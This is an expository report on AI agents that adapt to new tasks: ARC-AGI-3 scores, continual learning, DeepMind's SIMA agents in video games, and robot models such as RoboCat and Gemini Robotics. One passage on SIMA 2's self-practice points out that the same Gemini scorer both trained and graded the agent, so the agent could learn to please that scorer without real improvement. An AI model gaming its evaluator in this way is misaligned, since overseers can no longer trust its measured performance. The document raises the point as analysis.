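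Scaffolds designed for the games had reached high scores earlier. In July, Zeng and colleagues scored about 99% on the public games with software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Such results are weaker evidence of general learning because people supplied part of the method. In an earlier trial with a handmade scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

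GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard setup and up to 99.9% with the adapter. In an adapter run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The model also needed far less experience with a new game than DQN, which took 10 million frames to learn one Atari game. Pretraining accounts for much of the difference, and developers can also practise on the 25 public games. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

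### Notes, context or new weights

In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to carry what it learns from one level to the next, but not from one game to another. Continual learning means building up skill over many tasks and keeping it. Researchers disagree about whether that requires changing the model's weights. The alternative is to save full records or notes as text and put them back into the context when they are needed.

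The best recent evidence for text comes from these same games. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in July 2026, the company found that the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old context instead of cutting it off raised the overall score to 38.3%. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. The gain was probably about threefold, since OpenAI's "tripled" fits better with the 13.3% that Zeng and colleagues give for the public games than with the official 7.8% cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which would imply a fivefold rise. Even a threefold gain is large for unchanged weights, and much of the model's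 apparent inability to learn came from losing its earlier reasoning and context.

Notes can be very compact. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, load and direction. People can read notes like these, correct them, delete them or give them to another model. This is harder to do with what a model learns by training its weights on new experience, as DeepMind's SIMA 2 does in its self-improvement. Such training also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones.

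The evidence on the other side is less direct. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower in the standard setup, which relies on notes alone. A model that must decide what to write down will sometimes leave out what it later needs. This is evidence against short notes, but not against long contexts or complete records. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's prize for papers by giving a model a full history of a game and letting it search that history with code.

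Physical skills are harder to teach through text. MR.Q became much better at new control tasks after practice that changed its weights, and it is hard to imagine written notes producing the same improvement in balance or grip. This isn't a direct comparison between learning from weight changes and learning from context, because nobody had trained MR.Q to learn from its context. The amount of data is also a problem. At the rate Gato's robot arm produced tokens, a context window of a million tokens would fill in just over six minutes. Summaries can make the window cover more time, but they leave out information.

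Storing a skill in the weights also saves processing when an agent uses the skill often. If a job needs 10,000 tokens of notes, doing it 1,000 times means processing 10 million tokens of notes, whereas a skill in the weights adds nothing to the input.

Context and notes now seem to be enough for a model to learn a self-contained task whose rules it can put into words. There is no comparable result for skills that build up over months of work. A fair test would give two copies of one model the same long series of jobs and the same budget. One copy would keep records, while the other would have its weights trained. The test would then compare them on later jobs and on the abilities they started with.

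## Agents that act in many video games: SIMA and SIMA 2

DeepMind uses commercial video games to train agents that each use a single set of weights to follow written instructions in many three-dimensional worlds. These games give the player a moving picture, a keyboard and a mouse, rather than the small grid and list of legal actions in ARC-AGI-3, and they usually keep running while the player thinks. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first agent, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), as a shift from individual games towards a general agent. SIMA 2 followed in 2025 and is a fine-tuned version of Gemini, Google's general model.

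### One interface for every game

An agent needs a way to see a new game and act in it, and programmers have often built this by hand. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a rival agent, lists the usual work: redefining the available actions, writing software to connect to the game, and labelling data. For example, the Minecraft setup for DreamerV3 had 25 special actions and made blocks break faster.

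*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA 1, an agent that takes in the screen image and a written instruction and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It gets no score and no access to the game's internal state, so the team can add a game without designing new inputs or outputs. The agent can also learn directly from recordings of people playing, because they see the same image and use the same controls.

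SIMA 2 has much the same interface, with video at 720p resolution, 96 keys, mouse clicks and small relative mouse movements. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses. Because actions and language are part of the same stream of text, the agent can also answer the user or write out its reasoning before it acts.

This interface mostly removes only one of the seven parts of adaptation cost. For SIMA 1, engineers still had to write scripts to install and start each game, get through the main menu and load a saved position from an expert's play. They also needed ways to test whether the agent had succeeded, since a commercial game doesn't signal when a player has, for example, piled up rocks to mark a spot. For some tasks, the team wrote programs that look for particular words on the screen. For others, people with at least 16 hours' experience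 of the game judged videos of the attempts, typically with five judges per video.

### One game, all games, or all but one

SIMA 1 learned by imitating people, mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Imitation alone can produce an agent that does whatever people usually do in a given place and pays little attention to the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues corrected for this while the agent was playing. They calculated its score for each action twice, with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerated the difference:

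adjusted score = score with instruction + λ · (score with instruction − score without)

Suppose the agent scores walking forward at 2 and jumping at 0 without an instruction, and with the instruction "jump" it scores both at 1. The two actions are then equally likely. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 0 for walking and 2 for jumping, which makes jumping about 7.4 times as likely as walking. This adjustment noticeably improved the agent's success in three research environments.

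The main experiment tested whether training on many games improves an agent's performance in each one. Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA 1 with specialists that had each trained on recordings from a single environment. SIMA 1 scored 67% higher on average and did significantly better in all seven environments. An improvement of that size would raise a 30% success rate to about 50%. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so SIMA 1 spent only part of its training on any one game.

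Gato showed the opposite pattern on Atari, where the specialist network did much better. This is probably because SIMA's games have more in common. Players walk and look around in all of them, and the left mouse button grabs or uses an object in most of them. Some SIMA specialists may also have been weak baselines. The team had so few recordings of Goat Simulator 3 that they took precautions against overfitting and used the specialist's best version, from a third of the way through training.

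Abi Raad and colleagues also trained agents on all but one environment and tested each agent, with no practice, on the one left out. These agents almost always beat a version of SIMA that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. Some of the held-out environments were not entirely new to the agents, because SIMA's pretrained vision networks had been trained on footage from them. That footage included none from Goat Simulator 3, yet the agent trained without that game did about as well as its specialist.

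The totals were similar, but the specialists were better at actions specific to their own game, while the agents trained on the other games were better at skills common across games. An agent new to a game can go down a hill or pick out an object by its colour, but it has no way of knowing how that game's machines work.

SIMA 1 was still well below human level. On a set of tasks in the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players under the same strict judging. A version with no instructions succeeded 11% of the time.

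### How DeepMind built SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model fast enough to play in real time. The team trained it in stages in three research environments and seven commercial games, and each stage relied on people.

Most of the training data came from human play. Some players recorded themselves playing freely and later described what they had done. In other sessions, one person watched and gave instructions while another controlled the character. The second method produces better evidence of what an instruction means, because the instruction comes before the action. The team split the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each, filtered out poor material and had Gemini add more labels.

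Recordings of play contain no reasoning or conversation, so the team selected a relatively small number of good examples and had the larger Gemini Pro write thoughts and replies to fit the actions. They call the result bridge data. Some of it shows the agent doing nothing after it finishes a task, so that it learns to stop. During fine-tuning, the team also mixed in data from Gemini's original training, which they found crucial for preserving its general abilities.

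The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which each task consisted of a saved position, an instruction and a program that checked for success. The team got most of the tasks by placing people at random points in the games and asking them to suggest things to do nearby. Engineers wrote the checking programs by hand and also ran them on the human recordings to find more tasks. The team then removed any task that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

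So SIMA 2 needed players, annotators, people to think of tasks and engineers to write tests before it was tried in a new game. Much of the work for Gato was also done beforehand, but SIMA learned from people, so nobody had to train a specialist agent for each game first.

### Familiar games and new ones

In the environments it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players, whether people or programs judged the attempts. The tests were also harder than in 2024. Some required the agent to stop acting soon after it finished a task, and others required it to complete a whole sequence of instructions.

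The time limits lowered the human scores. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and players lost time to inattention and slow connections. Players did better without the limits, especially in combat, which was also one of SIMA 2's weaker areas. To hunt a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, then chase the deer if it runs. SIMA 2 was closest to human level at interacting with things and handling objects.

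The SIMA Team tested transfer on two games that it had kept out of training, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a game about building a Viking village that first went on sale in June 2024. In Minecraft, the team used 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, including mining coal and fighting zombies, while SIMA 1 could only collect dirt and fight spiders. The team tried each type in 15 different starting conditions and presumably counted a type if the agent succeeded in any of them, so the result doesn't mean that SIMA 2 succeeded in 52% of its attempts.

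SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before testing, but Gemini's pretraining had included plenty of text and images about the game. The SIMA Team chose it partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is the better test of unfamiliar material because it is recent and less widely discussed.

The team also recruited video game players who had never played these two games. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the MineDojo tasks and about 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that the agent's initial performance is approaching that of a human newcomer, but warns against relying too heavily on the comparison. People failed mostly because they ran out of time, and the agent failed because it explored badly.

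People also compare worst with the agent on a first attempt. Within two or three tasks they had learned the controls and the layout of the world, and the team no longer counted them as newcomers. SIMA 2 has only a short memory, and its training, unlike the Adaptive Agent's, did not reward learning across repeated attempts. A comparison after an hour of play would probably favour people by much more.

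The team also tried SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a story-based game with a suction tool unlike anything in the agent's training. With a person giving instructions throughout, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It worked out from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to keep the mouse button down. Its knowledge of language helped it use a new control, but one guided run isn't enough to judge how reliable the agent is.

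### What fine-tuning added and what it cost

The SIMA Team also ran the automatic tests from the ten training environments on Gemini models that had not been trained on the game data. Even after considerable work on their prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the more capable Pro succeeded 7.0% of the time.

The shared interface let a general model attempt every game with no new engineering, but the model failed at nearly everything. Gemini could presumably describe a campfire, but it couldn't reliably get a character to walk to one. The SIMA Team concludes that pretraining on language and images doesn't produce this kind of skill by itself and that developers have to train it explicitly. The evidence supports that conclusion for the Gemini models of 2025. Slow responses may account for some of the failures, but Pro, the larger model, still did better than Flash-Lite.

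Fine-tuning on games also made the model worse at other things. The SIMA Team measured the change with LiveCodeBench (programming), AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

| Test | Change after fine-tuning on recordings | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
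| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are percentages of the original model's score. If Gemini answered 60% of the science questions correctly, the finished agent would answer about 48% correctly.

The SIMA Team calls SIMA 2's losses in mathematics and science "modest", which seems too generous for a system whose main selling point is that it keeps a general model's abilities. SIMA 2 lost 15% of its mathematics score and nearly a fifth of its science score, even though the team had mixed in the original training material to prevent this. Losses that large would be a serious step backwards for a new version of Gemini. The description is fair if the alternative is an agent that can no longer hold a conversation, which other researchers have found when they trained models only on actions. SIMA 2 can still reason and talk.

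The team also says that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. This is true on average, as the mean loss across the three tests fell from 15.3% to 14.4%. But the loss doubled in coding and grew in science, while it shrank in mathematics. An AIME mathematics paper has only 15 questions, so some of that improvement could be chance.

One way to avoid the losses is to keep the general model unchanged and have it direct the agent. The SIMA Team tried this with Gemini Pro. At regular intervals, Pro processed the recent video, wrote an instruction for SIMA 2 and updated a written summary that served as its memory. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram, and did the opposite of a user's instruction after he had told them to. The team showed examples but gave no success rates. A practical advantage of this arrangement is that developers can replace the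 planner with a newer Gemini and keep the same agent.

### Practice without human demonstrations

Getting better at a new game would normally take more recordings of people playing it. The SIMA Team replaced the people with two more copies of Gemini. One, the task setter, generates a task that the agent can probably do, based on the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and the other copy scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score depends on whether the agent finished the task and whether it wasted actions. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

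This removes two of the larger jobs in adding a new game, collecting demonstrations and writing tests of success by hand. People still wrote the scoring instructions and adjusted them until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

The team first tried the method in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the success threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played the game for several hours.

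This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same Gemini scorer provided the training signal and graded the final test. An agent can learn to produce videos that a particular scorer rates highly without improving as much at the task itself. The human players had no chance to adapt to the scorer. The agent had also practised the tasks used in the test.

A second experiment is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. The SIMA Team let the task setter choose the tasks and steer practice towards weak skills, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. Afterwards, a person instructed the agent for an hour of play from the start of a new game. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter. The team didn't report whether this practice made the agent worse at other games or at mathematics.

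The team also used Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates a photorealistic world from a description, frame by frame, and responds to keyboard and mouse input. Generated worlds could in principle supply endless variety without a licence from a game studio. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in unfamiliar natural landscapes. Most of these tasks only required finding the way to something, and Gemini again scored the results.

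Generated worlds don't last long enough for much else. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for about a minute. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that those of its 2026 successor, Genie 4, last up to two minutes. *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4* adds that a Gemini model now follows the generated images, splits goals into steps and checks that each action worked. These tasks are close to what Gemini did in SIMA 2's practice. But an hour of building in ASKA would need a world that stays consistent 30 times as long as Genie 4's.

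### Rival agents

Other groups have looked for cheaper sources of training data. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos posted by players who also show a small picture of a gamepad, with each button lighting up as they press it. The researchers trained a network to read these pictures, and it identified buttons with about 96% accuracy. This gave them 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games, without paying anyone to play. They then covered up the gamepad pictures so that their agent, NitroGen, couldn't copy the button presses from them.

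NitroGen uses a standard gamepad layout for every game. Magne and colleagues held out one game at a time, fine-tuned NitroGen on a limited amount of play from it, and compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data. In a three-dimensional action game, with 30 hours of data, pretraining raised the success rate by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and only 5% in tasks specific to that game. (These are relative gains, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate from 25% to 38%.) Common skills transfer well, but an agent still has to learn what is specific to a game from that game. Abi Raad and colleagues found the same pattern with SIMA 1, which had a different interface and a hundredth as many games.

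NitroGen can't follow instructions or plan, because it only reacts to one frame at a time. Its data is also skewed toward action games played with a gamepad.

When a recording doesn't include the player's key presses, a network can try to infer them from the video. *D2E* (2025) reports that one such network, trained on several games, had 63% keyboard accuracy on an unfamiliar shooting game, Battlefield 6. It matched or slightly beat a network trained for a single game. If this holds more widely, developers won't need a separate labelling tool for each game.

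Training on a particular game can still take a lot of human effort. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an agent that first learned from about 2,400 hours of play, partly from the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. It then trained on about 1,000 more hours of annotated play from that game alone, and finally with reinforcement learning. The survey also distinguishes playing many games with one set of weights from playing an unseen game, which needs its own test.

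### General models on thousands of games

*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of that kind. It had 14 open models play 5,734 small independent games by keyboard and mouse, without training them on any of the games. Writing a test of success for each game would have been impractical, so a video model graded every attempt on a five-level scale from no progress to completion. Its grades were within one level of a human's 90.4% of the time, while two humans agreed that closely 93.0% of the time.

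The models played most games badly, and most attempts made little progress. A model counted as making partial progress if it raised its score or reached a new area. Without a record of its earlier moves, the best model did so in 19.5% of runs on the main set of 5,630 games and in 37.0% on a smaller set of 104. It used only about six minutes of one graphics processor's time per game, so adding a game had come to require very little computing.

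The models had some advantages that SIMA 2 lacks. The game paused while they computed their next action, so slow responses can't explain the failures. Having the models choose actions nine times as often helped only slightly. Several of them had been built specifically to operate computers with a keyboard and mouse, but they did no better than general models of similar size. One general model was given instructions to move with the arrow keys but kept pressing "d", even though nothing happened.

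Adding more to the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Worked examples reduced progress, and a record of earlier moves lowered the average score, though it helped some models, including Google's open model Gemma 4. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, preserving a model's earlier reasoning greatly improved its results. The difference may come from the models as much as from the games, because Varghese and colleagues tested fairly small open models that gave short answers, and left out SIMA 2 and the leading commercial models.

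Their results therefore don't show how well the best general models of late 2026 would play. The 3.2% and 7.0% figures for untuned Gemini are also a year old, and models have since become much better at unfamiliar games, as the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. But ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based and have few legal actions, so they don't test the quick, precise control that SIMA's games require. Running the newest Gemini on SIMA's tests without fine-tuning would show how much of the gap remains.

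DeepMind was still presenting SIMA 2 in August 2026, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described the company's next project. The project uses EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe for more than 20 years. DeepMind wants to study agents that keep learning without forgetting, remember more than fits in a context window, and plan over weeks or longer. SIMA 2 is weak in these areas, since it has a short memory and struggles with long tasks. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game.

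## One model for many robot bodies

SIMA 2 could play an unfamiliar game without new controls because every game accepted the same keyboard and mouse. Robots have no such shared interface. Their arms differ in length and number of joints, their cameras sit in different places, and a command that closes a two-fingered gripper doesn't specify how a five-fingered hand should move. Roboticists use the term "embodiment" for the body, sensors and controls through which an agent acts. A model moved to a new robot often has to handle a new task and a new room as well as a new embodiment.

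### Why robots are a hard case

Language models learned from text that people had written for other purposes, but almost nobody records a robot arm's movements except to collect training data. Researchers therefore have to make the recordings themselves, and can do so no faster than the robot moves. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. At 20 seconds each, a million recordings would take one robot 231 days of continuous work. Even so, O'Neill and colleagues acknowledged that the collection might be too small and narrow to produce generalisation like that of language models.

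Failure also has worse consequences on a real robot than in a simulator, since a bad movement can break the robot or injure someone, and somebody has to reset the scene. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) point out in *RoboCat* that programming a robot to reset its own workspace is often almost as hard as the task itself.

### RoboCat

RoboCat was the first large transformer to handle many dexterous tasks on several kinds of real robot arm. Bousmalis and colleagues kept most of Gato's design but trained the network on robot tasks instead of a mixture of games, text and pictures. They trained it on 240 tasks and later fine-tuned copies on 13 more, bringing the paper's total to 253. Many of these tasks are similar. For example, lifting an apple and lifting a gear count as separate tasks.

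A user sets RoboCat a task by giving it a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl. The researchers could also train it on failed attempts, because any recording is a correct demonstration of how to reach the result shown in its last frame.

To add a task, people steer the robot through it 100 to 1,000 times, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on the recordings. The copy then practises alone and produces many more recordings, which go into the training data for the next general version. To make this solo practice possible, the researchers trained networks to recognise success, using videos in which annotators had marked when the task was completed. They also paired tasks that undo each other, such as putting a piece of fruit in a bowl and taking it out again, so that nobody had to reset the scene.

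Bousmalis and colleagues repeated Gato's best-known test, stacking a blue object on a green one, with a version of RoboCat trained only on building tasks. After 500 demonstrations, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 60% for Gato using the same data. Relevant robot data probably helped more with this task than Gato's training on games and conversations, although RoboCat also encoded images differently and learned to predict future images.

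A harder test used a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand, which had twice as many degrees of freedom as any robot in the training data. RoboCat never succeeded with it without fine-tuning, but it lifted a gear in 56% of attempts after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations and in 86% after 1,000. The difficulty of the task mattered more here than the novelty of the body. On a familiar arm, RoboCat fitted wooden shapes into matching holes in only 6% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and 13% after 1,000.

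Testing also took robot time. For each new task, the researchers tested a saved version of the network 25 times at every 5,000 training steps, then tested the best one 100 more times. Ten saved versions would require 350 attempts, more than the number of demonstrations in the smaller sets.

RoboCat's breadth did not lower its average success rate on a standard stacking test. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 79% for specialists and 78% for Gato. But there were large differences on individual sets of shapes. On one, RoboCat succeeded 68% of the time and Gato 96%.

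### Pooled recordings and vision-language-action models

Bousmalis and colleagues produced most of their own data, while O'Neill and colleagues collected 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, each with its own cameras and conventions. They picked one camera view from each dataset and converted every command into seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

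The researchers used the data to train two existing designs. One of them, RT-2, is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA begins as a network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. RT-2 writes each movement as a short string of whole numbers, as if movements were another language. Training continues on a mixture of web material and robot recordings, and the network learns to imitate the movements in the recordings. In use, it runs in the same kind of loop as Gato, but with a written instruction instead of a demonstration.

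This design is attractive because knowledge from the web may carry over to movement. For example, a robot may be able to pick up a stapler that never appears in its recordings, because the network was trained on captioned pictures of staplers.

The same value in the shared format can mean different movements on different robots. If one arm's recorded forward movements range from −5 to 5 centimetres per step, the program rescales them to run from −1 to 1 and divides that range into 256 bins, so a movement of 1.5 centimetres becomes 0.3 and falls in bin 166. On another arm, the recorded values might be speeds between −20 and 20 centimetres per second, and bin 166 would mean about 6 centimetres per second. O'Neill and colleagues left such differences in place. The network had to infer from the image and the instruction which kind of robot it was controlling, much as Gato had to distinguish joystick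 actions from text.

Training on data from nine kinds of robot arm produced better results than training only on data from the robot being tested, even though the researchers had added nothing to account for the differences between the arms' bodies.

### Gemini Robotics 1.5 and motion transfer

DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, released in March 2025, needed specialist versions for two of its robots, and those versions could do little beyond variations on their training tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that controls three robots with one set of weights. The robots are ALOHA (a two-armed research robot), a pair of Franka arms, and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik.

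The new model can write a few words of reasoning before it moves, which noticeably improves its progress on multi-step tasks. In one run, Apollo was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The model then wrote a note to pick it up with the left hand, and the robot did.

For longer jobs, DeepMind adds a planner called Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"). The planner looks at the scene, breaks the job into steps, sends each step to the VLA as a written instruction and checks whether it worked. On a set of long tasks that included sorting rubbish by local rules and packing a suitcase, the choice of planner mattered a great deal:

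| Cause of failure in a step | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending the step too early or late | 6% | 4% |
| Failed movement | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The same VLA moved the robot in both cases. Failures fell by half only with a planner that had extra training for physical scenes, so a general model and a good set of movements were not enough by themselves. The tests on the Franka arms also used a VLA with additional training for long tasks.

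DeepMind trains the VLA with a method it calls motion transfer, which helps the model share skills between bodies. The method comes with a new network design and is meant to align the movements of different robots and extract what they have in common. DeepMind has published hardly any details, so outsiders have to judge the method by its results.

To measure these, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained three versions of the model. One learned from a single robot's data, another from all the robots' data without motion transfer, and the last from all the data with it. They then tested each robot on tasks that only a different robot had demonstrated. The single-robot versions did poorly, as one would expect. The other results depended on how much data the robot had of its own:

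| Robot | Its own data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Further effect of motion transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Plentiful | Small | Clear improvement |
| Franka pair | Moderate | Helpful | Clear improvement |
| Apollo | Scarce | Largest improvement | Smaller improvement |

Apollo, the robot with the least data, gained the most from the other robots' recordings, which is the main economic argument for a shared model. It gained less from the method designed for sharing. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that alignment works less well when the bodies are very different, such as a humanoid and a pair of arms. But Apollo also had the fewest recordings to align, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Testing ALOHA with most of its data removed would help.

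Many of the paper's results are progress scores, which give partial credit. In a test of hanging a hat on a hook, the robot earns 0.5 for grasping the hat, 0.75 for trying to hang it and 1 for succeeding. A robot that tried to hang the hat every time but never succeeded would score 75%. For the transfer tests, the researchers also measured complete successes, and they found that skills carried over to robots that had never practised them.

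Running these comparisons on real machines would have been slow, so the researchers did more than 90% of the test runs during development in a simulator. They had matched it to the laboratory closely enough that it usually ranked competing versions in the same order as real tests did. Simulation reduces the evaluation work needed to adapt a model, but somebody has to build a simulated scene for each new setting and match it to the real one.

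### Gemini Robotics 2

In July 2026, DeepMind extended the VLA from a humanoid's upper body to its whole body. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Carolina Parada (2026), the company's head of robotics, describes a typical job in which Apollo 2 fetches a watering can from a table, walks a few steps to some shelves and puts it in a bin at the bottom.

DeepMind also published success rates for individual tasks, all from the same set of weights. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them.

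| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
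| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Sort assorted tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The model covers very different bodies, but it is unreliable on most of these tasks. The SharpaWave hands average 48.8%, or 38% without the unscrewing task. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) plausibly attributes the gap between screwing a bulb in and taking it out, which involve the same hand and object, to the need to hold the bulb in line with the socket while turning it. The gripper results are higher, but the Franka robot did different tasks, so the table doesn't show that simple grippers are better than hands.

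DeepMind also tested the planner, now called Gemini Robotics ER 2, by having it give instructions to a person operating the robot remotely. This setup scored 74.0%, compared with 60.0% when the VLA moved the robot. A person can make sense of a vague instruction and recover from a bad grip, so some of the 14-point difference reflects poor instructions that the person corrected. Even with a human at the controls, about a quarter of the attempts failed, so better movement alone would not have solved the problem.

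Specialising the planner for robots didn't automatically make it safe around people, either. In figures that Utomo also reproduces, the previous planner, ER 1.6, followed safety instructions 47.2% of the time, while Claude Opus 5, a general model with no special training for robots, followed them 95.9% of the time. ER 2 reached 97.9%. Anyone who replaces a general model with a specialised one therefore has to retest for abilities the general model already had.

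### New robots from fewer than 200 examples

At the same time, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. Parada reports that it can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Gato needed 500 demonstrations to learn one new stacking task on an arm it had already been trained on, and RoboCat needed up to 1,000 to learn to lift a gear with a new arm. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the amount of data needed has clearly fallen.

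*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's technical summary of the model, gives success rates for two robots that were absent from the main training, the inexpensive, open-design SO101 and a robot from the company Dexmate. DeepMind tested both versions of the On-Device model with increasing hours of data per task.

| New robot | Version 1, least to most data | Version 2, least to most data |
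|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 when both were given the same amount of data. Its lead was 7 to 11 points with the least data and 42 to 47 points with the most. This is good evidence that better pretraining reduces the data needed for each new robot.

The final success rates, however, are low for practical work. A robot that succeeds 75.6% of the time completes three steps in a row only 43% of the time, if failures are independent and it can't retry. At a 53.3% success rate, that falls to 15%. In the break-even rule, DeepMind has made c, the cost of adding a robot, quite small, but L, the cost of poor performance, may be large enough to cancel the saving. An owner could collect more data to reduce L, but that would raise c.

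The figures are also imprecise. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/45, so each may be based on as few as 45 attempts. If so, the margin of error on the 75.6% figure would be about plus or minus 12 points.

Parada describes adaptation to robots with drastically different shapes and sensors, but the technical summary lists robots with many joints and tasks unlike the training data as known weaknesses. Most of the tests used stationary robots with two arms, and fast adaptation among such robots is well supported. Extending the claim to any robot would require tests on hands with many fingers or on robots that walk.

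### The 96% result in car factories

DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success was 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

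These are relative gains. If they applied to sealing a ziplock bag, the July figure of 40% would rise to between 52% and 80%. They can't apply to every task, since a 30% gain on precise insertion would take that figure above 100%. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to justify from these numbers. In July, Parada described that as something the company was still working towards.

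Part of the improvement came from a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, which DeepMind used to produce training material. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Argon builds a detailed digital copy of a scene recorded by real cameras and generates thousands of simulated practice runs in it. Researchers combine these with demonstrations on real robots. Argon also examines videos of failed attempts to help find the cause, and the researchers then test possible fixes in simulation and on robots. These methods target two of the largest parts of the work of adaptation, data collection and evaluation, but people still record the scenes, provide real demonstrations and run the final tests. DeepMind also hasn't separated the effect of the simulated runs from the effects of other changes between versions.

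The factory test took place on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order needed for the cars on the line. The planner kept track of the work while the VLA moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, told reporters that the models had improved greatly in a few weeks of further training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

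The 200 tasks show the model's breadth, and the 96% shows how well it did one job after those weeks of extra training. Neither figure shows that one set of weights can do many tasks that well. The factory result is still a considerable achievement for a general robot model, since real production lines are less tidy than laboratories, and the nearest task in the July table, sorting tools into kits, succeeded 78.9% of the time with a different robot.

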